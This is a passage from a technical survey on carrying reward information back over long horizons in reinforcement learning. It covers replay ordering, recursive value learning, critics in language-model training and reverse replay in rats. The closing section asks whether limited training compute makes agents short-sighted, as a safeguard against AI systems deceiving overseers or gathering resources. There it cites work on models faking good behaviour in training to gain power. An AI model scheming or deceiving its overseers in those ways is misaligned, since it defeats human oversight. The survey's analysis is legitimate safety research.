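Schaul and colleagues introduced prioritized experience replay in 2015. It samples individual transitions instead of episodes and favours those with large TD errors. Their motivating example was Blind Cliffwalk, a chain in which every state has one right and one wrong action, a wrong action ends the walk, and the only reward is at the end of the chain.

With 16 states, an agent that acts at random gets the reward about once in 65,536 walks. A walk lasts two moves on average, so when the agent first gets the reward, the buffer holds about 131,000 transitions, only one of which has a reward. Even with a table and α = 1, uniform replay needs about 262,000 draws to carry the reward back to the start. It has to draw the rewarded transition first, then one of about two copies of the correct move before it, then one of about four, and so on. Always drawing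 the transition with the largest current TD error would take 16 draws, because at first only the rewarded transition has an error above zero, and each update creates an error one state further back.

Recomputing every error before each draw would take too much computation, so the program stores each transition's error from its last replay. When a state's estimate changes, the transitions that lead to the state keep their old priorities until the program draws them again. Prioritized sweeping avoids this by raising the predecessors' priorities immediately. A large TD error can also come from a wrong target, as Hong and colleagues point out, and then the program uses its updates to learn a wrong value. At 10 million Atari frames, prioritized replay improved DQN's median by less than one percentage point.

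DisCor, published by Kumar, Gupta and Levine in 2020, reduces the weight of updates whose targets are probably wrong. A second network estimates how far the next state's value is from its true value, and the larger this estimated error, the less weight the update gets. In the corridor, the last square's target is correct from the start, since it contains only the reward. The square before it gets full weight once the last square's estimate is right, and so on, so the weights should produce a backward order without any record of predecessors. In Hong and colleagues' tests, however, the estimated errors grew so large that DisCor gave most updates hardly any weight, and learning stalled. They used their own implementation, which had reproduced the original result on the Atari game Pong.

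### Searching backward through a graph of experience

Replaying one episode backward updates only the states on that episode's path. If the agent once walked from A through B to the goal, and another time from C to B without reaching the goal, replaying the first walk does not update C. Hong and colleagues join the two walks at B by storing transitions as a graph with states as nodes. Their program starts from states in which an episode ended and trains on the transitions that lead into them, then on the transitions that lead into their predecessors, and so on.

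The program reduces each image to three numbers with a fixed random formula and uses them as a label to recognize repeated states. States with no recorded path to an ending would otherwise never get an update, so the program takes part of each minibatch from prioritized replay, 50% in one group of tasks and 20% in the other.

The simplest test of the graph method was a chain with a reward only at the far end, and all methods learned from the same pre-recorded random walks. The graph method reached the highest score after 30 backups. Episodic Backward Update needed about twice as many, and uniform replay, prioritized replay and DisCor had not solved the task after 100 backups.

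The graph method also did better than the others on two groups of image-based puzzles, Minigrid and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. Backward updates with β = 0.5 did worse than uniform replay in Sokoban, where the average estimate was far above the largest possible return. Giving the other methods up to eight times as many updates per step did not consistently help and often made them overestimate values.

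In the image tasks, the backward order may not explain the gain. The program copied its target network only at intervals of 1,000 or 10,000, and, as Rotinov argued, the order of updates has no effect while the targets are frozen. The gain may instead come from which transitions the program draws, since the graph favours those on a route to an ending. An experiment by Hong and colleagues supports this explanation. They set β = 0 for Episodic Backward Update, switched off the mixing with prioritized replay, and let the graph method follow only one predecessor at a time. The graph method still did better, and the remaining difference was that it could switch from one episode to another where their paths met.

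The method requires states to recur. In the building with two doors per room, where routes never rejoin, the graph would be a tree, and searching it would give little more than replaying episodes one by one. The method also requires tasks where the goal is to reach a final state. An agent that collects rewards along the way may have no such state from which to start the search.

### Joining halves

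All these methods still carry reward information through every state on the way. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, instead build long-range values from shorter ones. Their critic estimates a value V(s, g) for every pair of a state s and a goal g. In a deterministic environment, this value is γ raised to the number of steps from s to g. If a recorded path from s to g passes through w, the two parts multiply:

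V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g)

The method, called DCRL, repeatedly halves a stretch of recorded experience until it reaches single steps, whose value is γ. It then trains from the shortest pieces up, updating both halves of a piece before the whole. Each round joins pieces in pairs, so after j rounds it has values for pieces of 2^j steps. A path of H steps therefore needs about log₂H rounds, or 11 for 2,048 steps.

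Suppose a table holds an estimated number of steps for every pair of states, starting at zero, and each pass updates single steps first, then longer stretches. The estimate for a stretch of 2^j steps moves a fraction α towards the sum of the estimates for its two halves, which the same pass has just updated. This is the backward equation with j in place of d. With α = 0.1, the estimate for a stretch of 2,048 steps reaches half the true length after about 100 passes. One-step backups in backward order need about 18,400 passes, and each kind of pass makes roughly 2,000 updates. The faster method needs a larger table, because a path of 2,048 steps has about 2 million pairs of states.

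Each join adds error, and a path made of H short pieces needs H − 1 joins whatever order they are made in, so joining halves doesn't reduce the number of places where errors can enter. Jeon and Lee accordingly derive the same kind of upper bound for their method as for n-step TD, with the total error growing in proportion to H/n. They say their method has an advantage because correct information has to pass through fewer stages in a limited training run.

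The experiment used the combination lock of Park and colleagues, adapted so that any state could be a goal, with lengths from 256 to 2,048. All methods made 5 million updates, and the ones compared here used exact targets for distances of up to 64 steps. To cover 2,048 steps, 64-step TD then needs 31 more backups in a row, while joining halves needs five. The error is the average difference, in steps, between the estimated and true distance for pairs of states at least half the lock apart.

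At length 2,048, 64-step TD had an error of 9.1, while DCRL's error was nearly the same as at shorter lengths. To test whether the order mattered, Jeon and Lee also trained a version that joined halves in random order. Its error at length 1,024 was 1.61, slightly better than DCRL's 1.78, but it rose to 3.72 at 1,536 and 9.14 at 2,048, about the same as TD's. The order mattered only for the longest chains. Even the larger errors were under 1% of the average distance between the pairs, and the wrong action in the lock adds so many steps that errors of this size wouldn't change which action looks best.

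The differences were larger in simulated robot tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for the five hardest. Each had a billion transitions, except the four-cube task, which had 100 million.

| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| 24-button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
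| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

In the giant maze, training on the whole before the halves lowered the success rate from 93% to 18%. Splitting at a random point instead of the middle made almost no difference (92%), so the order seems to matter more than an exactly even split. The cube tasks are shorter than the maze, yet DCRL did much worse on them than SHARSA, which chooses subgoals. Jeon and Lee conclude that length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard.

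DCRL has a second training objective because joining halves gives only the length of the recorded route, which may contain detours. This objective uses n-step targets with goals from anywhere in the data, so that DCRL can find shorter routes that combine several recordings. On ten standard tasks, the average success rate was 68% with both objectives, 45% without the second one and 39% without the bottom-up order.

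The multiplication rule also requires a deterministic environment. With random transitions, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Jeon and Lee leave this case for future work.

### Reverse replay in the rat brain

Rats also replay their experience backward. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. In 2006, Foster and Wilson reported that when rats paused after running along a track, the cells for the places they had just passed fired again in reverse order, in much less time than the run had taken. Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster found in 2016 that reverse replay became more frequent when the reward at the end of the track increased, but forward replay did not.

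Replaying steps in backward order can carry information about a reward back along the learner's path. In 2018, Mattar and Daw proposed a theory that treats each replayed step as a backup and calculates which backup would be most useful at a given moment. In their model, a backup's usefulness is its gain, meaning how much it would improve the animal's later choices, multiplied by its need, meaning how often the animal can expect to visit that place. After an unexpected reward, gain is largest just before the place where the value has changed, so replay runs backward. Before the animal sets off, need is largest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forward. Prioritized sweeping ranks states by how much their values would change, which is similar to gain, but ignores how likely the agent is to visit them.

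Reverse replay is compatible with the slow backward shift of dopamine responses in mice. One reverse replay per trial speeds up learning greatly only if each replay changes the values a lot, according to the backward-order formula. If the changes are small, the TD error still takes many trials to move from the reward to the cue, unless the animal replays each trial many times.

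## Critics for long token sequences in language-model training

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who train it by reinforcement learning treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The action fully determines the next state, which is the current state with that token added. The reward usually comes once, at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that developers commonly set γ = 1, which is possible because every answer has a finite length.

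With γ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Distant rewards are not discounted, whereas γ = 0.99 would shrink a reward 4,096 tokens away to about 10^−18 of its size, and γ = 0.999 would shrink it to 1.7%. If a critic in this setting fails to account for distant rewards, the cause is therefore its training.

Reward information has to travel back over long token sequences in language-model training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. A model that works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, takes 10 to 100 turns or more. In one test on software repair, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

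### One λ for the policy, another for the critic

The standard training method with a critic is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples a batch of answers and calculates an advantage for each token, which estimates how much better that token was than the model's average choice at the same point. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, while limiting how far the policy can move at once.

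Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the critic's TD errors, giving later ones less weight:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here δ_t is the TD error at token t, and the value after the last token is zero. The program also trains the critic, using as its target the old estimate V(s_t) plus a sum of the same kind:

target_t = V(s_t) + δ_t + γλ_Vδ_{t+1} + (γλ_V)²δ_{t+2} + …

This target is the λ-return. Many programs use the same number for λ and λ_V, but λ_V determines how far each critic update carries the reward back, while λ determines how much the policy relies on the critic instead of the actual outcome.

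Suppose the critic's estimates before the four tokens of a short answer are 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and the answer turns out to be wrong. With γ = 1, the advantages are:

| Token | Estimate before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.075 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

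With λ = 0, the program gives the first token a positive advantage and the second a negative one. This is correct if the critic's estimates are right, but the actual outcome affects only the last token's advantage. With λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the critic's estimate, so the first token gets a negative advantage because of a mistake that came after it. Other answers that begin with the same token will turn out to be correct, and over many answers the advantages average out to the right value even if the critic is wrong, but they are noisier.

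### How far one-step targets would carry the reward

With λ_V = 0, the target for every token except the last is the critic's estimate at the next token. Before each update, PPO calculates these targets from a frozen copy of the critic, so the update can complete at most one backup, as each copy of a target network allows at most one.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on mathematics problems for 800 updates, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and another on tasks in a computer terminal for 200 updates, with sessions of up to 65,536 tokens. A one-step critic that started from zero could carry the reward back at most 800 tokens in the first case, a fifth of the longest answers, and 200 tokens in the second, or 0.3% of the longest sessions. The true share for the terminal tasks would be somewhat higher, because part of each session is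 terminal output, which the model doesn't write. If each update moved the estimates only a tenth of the way to their targets, the limits would be about 80 and 20 tokens.

Wei and colleagues set λ_V = 1 rather than using one-step targets, and they trained the critics for 200 updates on mathematics and 250 on terminal tasks before training the policies. The calculation therefore describes only what a one-step critic would have faced with the same budget.

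It also treats the critic as a table with one entry for each distance from the end. A table with one entry for each possible text would do far worse, because two long answers almost never contain exactly the same text, so one-step updates would almost never pass anything on. A network can do better than either table. The critic starts as a copy of a language model, which can already tell many good arguments from bad ones. When it learns that a finished answer with a certain mistake is wrong, its estimates for unfinished answers with a similar mistake also fall, however far they are from the end. The ceiling therefore limits only how far backups alone could carry the reward. Generalization could carry it further, though not always to the right places.

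A larger λ_V speeds up the backups themselves. Each one then covers 1/(1 − λ_V) tokens on average, if the critic fits its targets perfectly:

| λ_V | Tokens per backup | Updates to cover 4,096 tokens | Updates to cover 65,536 tokens | Weight of an outcome 4,096 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 205 | 3,277 | 10^−91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 41 | 655 | 10^−18 |
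| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4 | 66 | 0.02 |
| 1 | the whole answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common choice for games and simulated robots is λ_V = 0.95. At that value, 800 updates would be enough for the mathematics answers if each update fitted its targets well, but 200 updates would be far too few for the longest terminal sessions.

The small weights in the last column harm the policy more than the critic. A weight of 10^−91 in a single target does the critic little harm, because later backups pass the reward on, as in the corridor, but the policy loses information. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of an early token depends almost entirely on how the critic's estimates change over the next hundred tokens. If the critic can't tell a good continuation from a bad one there, the actual outcome of the answer does nothing to correct the advantage.

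### Full returns, adaptive λ and no critic

Most developers avoid the chain of backups by setting λ_V = 1. With γ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the estimates in the target cancel, leaving R as the target for every token. A single update then trains the critic on the outcome as directly at the first token as at the last. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models use full returns, and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored.

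Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested what happens otherwise. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100%. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 answers. They first used λ = 0.99 for both the policy and the critic, and monitored the critic's explained variance:

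explained variance = 1 − Var(target − estimate) / Var(target)

An explained variance near 1 normally means that the critic predicts its targets well. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it rose quickly to nearly 1 while the policy's training stayed unstable. The targets consisted largely of the critic's own earlier estimates, which are easy to predict whether or not they are correct. High explained variance on such targets, like a small Bellman residual, can therefore occur alongside a large value error. When Qi and colleagues kept λ = 0.99 for the policy but set λ_V = 1, training became faster and steadier, and explained variance measured how well the critic predicted actual outcomes.

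They also found that the usual critic, whose output is unbounded, predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1. Since the value is a probability, they passed the output through a function that keeps it in that range, and the training reward then approached 1.

For the policy, a fixed λ below 1 treats long and short answers differently, because the weight of the outcome shrinks with every token. Length-adaptive GAE instead chooses λ from the length L of the answer:

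λ = 1 − 1/(cL)

The advantage then has a horizon of about c times the answer's length L. At the first token of a long answer, the actual outcome has a weight of about e^(−1/c), regardless of L. This weight is 0.00005 for c = 0.1, 0.14 for c = 0.5 and 0.51 for c = 1.5. With c = 0.5 and 4,096 tokens, λ is 0.9995.

In the small test, λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but scores on a separate competition, AIME 2025, fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, training was slower but the scores didn't fall. Length-adaptive GAE with c = 0.4 was the best compromise.

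Qi and colleagues then trained the same model on about 40,300 problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. Their full method did better than both a critic-based baseline and a method without a critic, and its critic had higher explained variance than the baseline's throughout. Both critics learned from full returns in that comparison, so the evidence against bootstrapped critic targets comes only from the small test.

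Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with the critic. The program samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage:

A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In GRPO, if 4 of 16 answers to a prompt are correct, every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. After DeepSeek-R1 showed strong results with GRPO in 2025, most open-source projects stopped using critics, which take a lot of compute to train and had a reputation for unreliable estimates.

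GRPO doesn't use a chain of backups, so there is no limit on how far back reward information can travel, but it gives good and bad steps in the same answer equal credit. It also needs several answers for each prompt, and the program has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

### When a critic helps

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy update rule and the same number of answers per update, and differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. The PPO critics learned from full returns, and the policy updates used length-adaptive GAE, with c ranging from 0.1 (heavy reliance on the critic) to 1.5 (light reliance).

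In two simulated control tasks, the horizon could be changed while everything else stayed fixed. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole up and balances it, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a two-legged robot run. In both tasks, the agent got its reward only at the end, after 5, 25 or 200 actions. For each setting, the table shows the smallest batch size where GRPO was ahead, or PPO no longer led, at that size and every larger one tested. "PPO ahead" means that PPO still led at the largest batch size.

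| Task | Length | PPO with c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | tie at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | tie from 16,384 | PPO ahead |
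| HalfCheetah | 200 actions | tie from 256 | PPO ahead | PPO ahead |
| Mathematics | up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO from 1,024 | tie from 1,024 | tie from 256 |
| Terminal | up to 65,536 tokens | not tested | tie at 2,048 | tie at 2,048 |

PPO usually did better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO caught up as the batches grew. Longer tasks required larger batches for GRPO to catch up. Relying heavily on the critic made PPO easier to overtake.

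Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely each method's update points in the direction that would truly improve the policy. The expected cosine of the angle between the two directions is approximately

a / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and a is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would give. A cosine of 1 means exactly the right direction. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers both the noise and a. Larger batches average out noise, but they can't repair a systematic error in direction, so the advantage of heavy bootstrapping disappears first.

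GRPO without the division has a = 1, but its noise grows with the length of the task. In HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues measured ν = 144 for 5 actions and ν = 4,032 for 200 actions. By the formula, a batch of 1,024 gives a cosine of 0.94 in the short task and 0.45 in the long one. The long task needs a batch of about 65,000 to reach 0.97. GRPO doesn't have to pass rewards back along a chain, but it needs more samples when the horizon is long, much like Monte Carlo learning.

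With language models, the best PPO variant scored 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than GRPO on the mathematics tests when the batch had 4 or 16 answers. In the terminal tasks, both PPO variants beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and these tasks differ from the mathematics problems in much more than length. The evidence for the effect of the horizon alone therefore comes from the control tasks.

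A critic also requires computing time. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours on a high-end graphics processor compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 hours for training the critic in advance, but even with those hours PPO took less than half as much time as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing.

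In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with c = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, the critic supplies only the number subtracted from the outcome, and the policy doesn't bootstrap. Most of the critic's benefit therefore came from reducing noise.

### What a critic can predict from an unfinished answer

Full returns give the first token the right target, but the critic may still predict poorly from the first few tokens when outcomes depend heavily on chance. If a model solves every problem in a set half the time, even a perfect critic predicts 0.5 at the start of each answer and explains none of the variance in outcomes. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, a perfect critic explains all of the variance. Low explained variance at early tokens is therefore not enough to show that a critic is bad.

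Wei and colleagues measured the explained variance of two critics at each position in the mathematics answers. The plain critic sees only what the model sees, while the informed critic also sees the reference answer and a worked solution. After 100 training steps, the plain critic explained 53% of the variance at the last token and the informed critic 97%. Near the start of an answer, they explained almost the same amount. Knowing the correct answer makes it easy to check a finished solution but helps little in predicting whether this model will find it. The policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.9 points of each other on validation problems.

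Checking whether a critic is wrong at early tokens requires measuring the true probability of success there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TPPO* by stopping answers at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length, having the model finish each partial answer 128 times, and counting the correct results. This took about 5.9 million continuations across two methods and five training checkpoints.

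In one example, an answer correctly solved one case of a problem and then wrongly claimed that it had found the only solution. The measured probability of success fell by 0.99, while an ordinary PPO critic's estimate rose by 0.04. Over all the answers, Wang and colleagues found that the critic's estimate moved in the right direction from one point to the next 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance.

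This critic learned from full returns (λ_V = 1), so its failure can't be explained by reward information not reaching early tokens. Every token in an answer has the same target, the final outcome, which doesn't show which token changed the likely outcome. The critic has to infer that by comparing many answers that differ in many ways at once.

The test is noisy because a probability measured from 128 continuations can easily be off by 0.04. Small changes therefore often appear to go in the wrong direction, and no critic could score close to 100%. But the results were nearly the same when Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than the estimated error. In a comparison with a fixed policy, the ordinary critic got 51.2% of these larger changes right.

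Their own method, Tracking-Value PPO, changes the form of the critic. Suppose an unfinished answer has a 50% chance of success, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the next token is three times as common in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, Bayes' rule makes the odds 3 to 1 and the value 0.75. If the token after that is nine times as common in failures, the odds become 1 to 3 and the value 0.25. In logarithms, each token adds a number to the odds, so the critic outputs one number f for each token and adds them up:

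V_t = 1 / (1 + e^−(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_t))

The critic learns from the final outcome, without bootstrapping. Because f₂ is part of every later estimate, the errors in all those estimates contribute to its training. In the comparison with a fixed policy, this critic got the direction right 53.9% of the time. At each of the last four checkpoints during training, it was 4.9 to 7.4 points ahead of PPO's critic on changes larger than the estimated error.

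The policies improved a lot even though the almost random signal improved by only a few points. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6%, and for one with 8 billion it rose from 37.5% to 45.9%. Better estimates of the level may explain more of the gain than better estimates of the changes, because the advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often. On test answers, the new critic's estimates were closer to the measured probabilities at every position, though its errors grew towards the end. The critic has been tried only with models of up to 9 billion parameters and rewards of 0 or 1.

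Wang and colleagues also tested SPPO, which predicts one probability of success for the prompt and uses it for every token. It scored 35.6% and 38.0%, slightly better than PPO, and GRPO scored 35.4% and 38.5%. PPO's token-by-token estimates thus seem to have been no more useful than a single estimate per prompt, whereas Tracking-Value PPO's estimates were more useful.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics would help. They fixed one policy, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on full returns, and compared the critics' estimates for unfinished answers with the results of several continuations. The error was similar at every size but varied sharply between ten runs that differed only in random seed.

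Some researchers argue that estimating value is too hard for a network that must answer in a single pass. In some artificial decision problems, calculating the value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and complexity theorists believe a fixed-depth transformer can't solve all such problems in one pass. It can solve them if it writes out intermediate steps. The theory doesn't show that judging half-finished mathematics is one of these hard problems. Similar errors at every network size could also come from noisy targets, since each target is a single right or wrong outcome.

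Shan and colleagues' critic, GenAC, writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the current policy's average success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial answer correctly. Even GPT-5 estimated these probabilities poorly without enough information about the policy. GenAC approximated the values better than ordinary critics, its error fell more reliably with size, and policies trained with it kept improving after the others had levelled off. Because GenAC has to write a text for every estimate, it scores segments of an answer instead of single tokens.

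Extra information can also make prediction easier. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics information hidden from the policy. They used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, so the critic's estimates served only to reduce noise. The extra information must not depend on the token the policy is about to choose, or the average update would point in the wrong direction. Reference answers and other answers to the same prompt both meet this condition.

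The informed critic gave the best results in all four comparisons, with two or three runs each. The largest gain was on Sudoku puzzles that the model filled in over many turns, with up to 32,768 tokens. To judge an early move, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the partly filled grid can still be completed, which amounts to solving most of the puzzle, while a critic that sees the solution only has to compare the grid with it. On a task of predicting what programs do, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, and a critic that saw the three other answers in the group and their rewards did better than both.

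These gains seem to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a reference solution hardly helped the policy. The difference may come from the tasks. A wrong early entry in a Sudoku grid makes the attempt fail and can be caught immediately by checking it against the solution, but a mathematics answer can recover from an early mistake.

Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a baseline, TETHER, that mixes the critic's estimate with the average reward of the other answers in the group. It chooses the weights that would have best predicted the actual outcomes, so it falls back on the group average if the critic predicts badly.

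### Bootstrapping by token, by turn or not at all

A few methods for language models do use Bellman equations. ILQL (Snell and colleagues, 2022) applies implicit Q-learning to a fixed collection of text. Its targets are one-step, so each backup moves reward information back at most one token, apart from what the network gains by generalizing. ShiQ (2025) also derives a token-by-token loss from the Bellman equation and uses the language model's own outputs to represent the Q-values.

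Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), also from 2025, uses the Bellman equation without passing reward information back one token at a time. It adds up the residuals over the whole answer and squares the sum, rather than squaring each token's residual. The final reward is part of that sum, so it affects the update for every token at once. The drawback is that TBRM has to train all the tokens of an answer on one number, as with full returns.

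ArCHer, which Zhang describes as the pioneer of hierarchical training over several turns, trains a critic that scores whole turns and backs up from each turn to the one before. A separate policy learns to choose the tokens within a turn. The terminal sessions in Wei and colleagues' experiments had at most 64 turns and averaged 26 to 30. A one-step critic that scored turns could carry the reward back to the start of the longest session in 64 updates, about a third of the training run, while one that scored tokens would need up to 65,536 updates.

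The saving depends on how much the critic learns per update. If each update moved the estimates only a tenth of the way toward their targets, 200 updates would carry the reward back about 20 turns, too few for an average session. Two- or three-turn returns would then make up the difference with little downside.

Updating the critic once per turn instead of once per token also leaves fewer steps at which errors can enter. By the square-root formula for uncorrelated residuals, keeping the error at the start near 0.1 in a session of 65,536 tokens requires a typical residual of about 0.0004 per token. With 64 turns, a residual of about 0.012 per turn is enough. On the 0-to-1 scale of success probability, 0.0004 is a very demanding standard for a critic that often can't detect whether an answer is getting better or worse.

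Shorter chains have drawbacks too. A turn includes the environment's reply, which may be random, so the critic has to average over replies that the model can't control. Zhang also points out that the text of a session may not record the machine's full state, so identical texts may have different chances of success. A critic that scores only whole turns doesn't show which tokens within a turn mattered. In the software-repair example, an average turn has about 2,000 tokens, as many as a medium-length mathematics answer.

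A single long answer is one turn, so a turn-level critic gives only one estimate, for the prompt, and takes the final reward as its target, as SPPO does. Dividing the answer into segments is a compromise between token-level and turn-level critics. According to Wei and colleagues, segmental advantage estimation bootstraps only at segment boundaries. A 23,000-token answer divided into 500-token segments would need 46 backups instead of 23,000, but the estimate at each boundary would still have to be accurate enough to bootstrap from.

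## Whether limited training compute makes a learned value function short-sighted

A developer might train an agent with γ = 0.9999, which gives appreciable weight to rewards ten thousand steps away, but stop training before reward information has traveled back that far. The agent would then be short-sighted even though its objective counts distant rewards. People who worry that AI systems will deceive their overseers or gather resources for distant benefits would like to know whether they can rely on this short-sightedness.

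### The argument in four steps

The argument that limited compute makes agents short-sighted goes as follows:

1. One-step learning moves reward information back at most one transition per backup.
2. A training run makes only a limited number of backups one after another.
3. The values of states further from a reward than that number therefore contain no trace of it.
4. An agent that chooses its actions by these values will not act for the sake of that reward.

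All of this is true of value iteration that starts from zero, because k sweeps give the best total that the agent can collect in k moves. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safer reinforcement learning, makes the same connection. It notes that M steps of value iteration amount to optimizing with M-step myopia, in which the agent takes account of only the next M steps, and it uses this to set an agent's horizon deliberately. The equivalence also implies that a developer who has only enough compute for M sweeps gets an M-step myopic agent without having chosen one.

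Outside value iteration, every step of the argument has exceptions. For example, more compute does not always carry reward information further back, because only sequential backups do that, and much of the compute in a large run goes into bigger batches. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, reached the same skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates early in training when its batch was eight times the baseline size. With one-step targets, an update completes at most one of these sequential backups, whatever its batch size.

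### Which limit applies

How far ahead a value function extends depends on three lengths, and the shortest of them sets the limit:

distance covered ≈ min(H, 1/(1 − γ), reach)

The formula includes the task length H because no reward comes after the task ends. It is a rule of thumb, since rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry some weight.

Suppose a household robot makes ten decisions a second and its tasks last up to an hour. With γ = 0.9999, its effective horizon is 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes. Its critic uses one-step targets, starts from zero and copies its target network every 1,000 updates. A run of 2 million updates allows 2,000 successive backups, so reward information can travel back at most 2,000 decisions, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A reward ten minutes away has 55% of its full weight in the objective but contributes nothing to the robot's current value estimates.

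| Run | Task length | Effective horizon | Backups in a row | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million updates, γ = 0.9999 | 36,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | compute |
| 20 million updates, γ = 0.9999 | 36,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | discount |
| 2 million updates, γ = 0.999 | 36,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | discount |
| 2 million updates, γ = 0.9999, one-minute tasks | 600 | 10,000 | 2,000 | task length |

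With ten times as many updates, compute is no longer the limit. The target network was also far from limiting the full-length runs of DQN and its successors, which used γ = 0.99.

### Reasons to expect a limit in practice

The gap between the reach and the effective horizon could widen as developers give agents longer tasks and raise γ to match. Reusing old experience allows more backups without collecting more data, but it doesn't always work. In small-scale runs of OpenAI Five's training system, using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. These figures apply to PPO, the algorithm Berner and colleagues used, and Q-learning tolerates old data better.

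Tasks that happen in real time have a firmer limit. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a training run that starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July. No update in that run can depend on what an action causes more than six months later. Using full returns doesn't remove this limit, because the training program still has to wait for the outcome. If a task takes a month, a year of training allows at most twelve successive rounds of acting and learning from the results, however many copies of the agent work in parallel. Carlsmith similarly notes that there isn't enough time to train a model on many year-long episodes of maximizing a company's profit.

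A simulator that runs faster than real time relaxes this limit. So does a critic that bootstraps, since it can learn from the first week of a month-long task before the month is over. But until an outcome happens, a method can learn about it only through predictions.

### What removes the limit

Longer targets are the easiest remedy. With 20-step returns, the robot's 2,000 backups could cover 40,000 decisions, more than its longest task. Full returns need no chain of backups, and they are the usual choice for training language models, according to Yang and colleagues. The argument therefore doesn't apply to most language-model training. Long answers still make learning harder there, but because of noise and because it is hard to tell which token mattered.

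Updating in a better order can also help. If the program joins short stretches of experience into longer ones, 16 rounds of joining are enough to cover 36,000 decisions. Replaying episodes backward helps only if the program also computes the targets in backward order. With frozen targets, reward information moves back only one step each time the target network is copied, whatever the replay order.

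A neural network may assign value to states that no backup has reached. If the robot has learned that a nearly tidy kitchen is valuable, it may also give some value to a half-tidy kitchen ten minutes earlier because the two look alike. This estimate may be wrong, and the run is too short to correct it.

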